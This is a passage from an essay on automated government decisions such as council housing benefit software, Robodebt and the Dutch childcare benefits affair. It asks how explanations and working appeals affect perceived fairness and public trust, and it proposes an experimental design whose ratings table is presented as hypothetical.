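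Circumstances seem to matter too. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which some people gave their views before a leader decided and others did so afterwards. Speaking afterwards led to more negative emotions and a greater wish to withdraw, but only when the leader seemed confident. The experiments compared speaking early with speaking late, so they don't show that speaking late is worse than not speaking at all. Taken together, the studies make the frustration effect plausible enough that a council should watch for it, but not reliable enough to predict how its tenants will react.

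### Explanations that make a loss feel worse

Folger's work also suggests how an explanation could reduce acceptance. He argues that people resent a bad outcome most when they can easily imagine a better one and think somebody's improper conduct prevented it. In an experiment he describes, people lost a reward after unfair scoring. They were much more resentful if they believed they would have won with fair scoring than if they believed they would have lost anyway.

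The tenant's letter could easily provoke both thoughts. It shows how narrowly she missed the limit and that the council counted her tax refund. Once she learns that it shouldn't have, she knows exactly what she should have received and whose mistake stopped her. Without a remedy, she might have been calmer with a vaguer letter. (That would be a terrible reason to send her one, since she would also be less able to show that the refusal was wrong.)

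This is consistent with the experiments in which individual reasons made decisions seem fairer. Most people who receive an explanation don't find proof of a mistake in it, and the participants in those experiments were reading about somebody else. The effect of an explanation may depend on what it reveals, so an operator that makes many errors could receive less acceptance for clear letters than a more accurate operator would.

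### Confidence in the institution

The wider public learns about automated decisions mostly from other people's experiences and from the news. If polls showed a fall in confidence in government after Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits affair, it would be hard to tell whether the scandal was the cause, because other events at the time could also have changed people's confidence. Robodebt ended just before the pandemic, the Dutch government resigned during a lockdown, and Australians had elected a new government by the time the Royal Commission began its work.

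Researchers tracking trust can put the same question to a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or to the same people (a panel). Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have confidence in the tax authority before a scandal and 500 do afterwards. A cross-section would show only the fall of 10 percentage points. A panel might also show that 180 people lost confidence while 80 gained it, perhaps because the inquiry into the scandal impressed them. But people who distrust institutions may stop answering a panel's surveys, which would make confidence look higher than it is.

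The most useful study would compare changes in trust among people the system had harmed with changes among similar people it hadn't. If confidence fell from 60% to 30% among parents who had wrongly lost childcare benefit, and from 60% to 50% among other parents, the 20-point difference between the two falls would be a better estimate of the effect on confidence than either fall alone. That estimate would still be too high if the pandemic had also hit the affected families harder.

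Such a survey should ask about each institution separately. An Australian who lost confidence in the Department of Human Services might have gained some in the Federal Court, and a question about trust in "the government" would combine the two. A question about trust in artificial intelligence would be irrelevant, because averaging someone's income takes only simple arithmetic.

### Does the benefit of an explanation wear off?

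Explanations can make decisions seem fairer at first. People rely less on systems that keep making mistakes, and they can return to one that improves. These findings partly support the idea that an explanation alone wins early trust that fades once people discover nothing can be changed, while effective correction keeps their trust. But the findings come from different people in different positions, and the improving system in the house-search study only gave better advice the next time, without correcting anyone's past decision.

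Correcting a decision could also reduce trust in the software. A tenant who wins her appeal learns that the panel works and that the software was wrong about her. She might then reasonably trust the council more and its software less.

The fading might also be hard to see in an average. Suppose the software is right about 95% of tenants, and the other 5% find that they can't get its mistakes corrected. If trust among that 5% falls by 2 points on a seven-point scale, average trust among all tenants falls by only 0.1 points. A council that surveyed everyone could conclude that its explanations were working well, even though the tenants who had tested them had lost trust.

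### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies randomly varies both explanations and a real power to change decisions while following the affected people over time. Running such a study on housing benefit would be wrong, and in England unlawful, because some claimants would have no way to correct a refusal. Running it in a paid job with small bonuses would be safer.

Researchers could have 1,200 people each complete one task a month for a year, with software deciding whether their work earns a £5 bonus. They would divide the participants at random into six groups. Half the participants would receive an explanation of each refusal. Within each half, a third would have no appeal, a third could send comments to a person who can't change the result, and a third could appeal to a reviewer who can. The software would wrongly refuse everyone in the same three months, so that every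 group saw the same number of mistakes. At the end, the researchers would reveal the errors and pay the bonuses they had wrongly withheld.

Each month, participants would rate how fair the decisions were, whether the operator had the right to make them, and how likely a mistake was to be corrected. The researchers would need to keep asking people who stopped doing the tasks, since otherwise the angriest participants would disappear from the results. If the prediction is right, average fairness ratings in four of the groups might look something like this:

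| Group | First month | Twelfth month |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no appeal | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Explanation, no appeal | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| No explanation, working appeal | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Explanation and working appeal | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The important result would be how much the advantage of an explanation shrinks when there is no appeal. Here it falls from 1.0 to 0.1, and the prediction would be wrong if it stayed near 1.0 all year. The groups who could only send comments would test the frustration effect. If repeated useless comments make people feel worse treated, these groups' ratings should eventually fall below those of people with no appeal at all.

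A working appeal also pays out money, which could explain any advantage it has. The researchers could add a group that receives the same sums at the same times as an unexplained bonus. If those participants were just as satisfied, the money would matter more than the correction.

Studying public confidence would require a larger experiment, because people hear about one another's cases. Researchers could ask 40 councils that already provide the legal minimum to add a faster, independent review panel, and draw lots to decide the order in which they start. Annual surveys of residents, including people who had never claimed anything, could then compare councils that had the panel with those still waiting for it.
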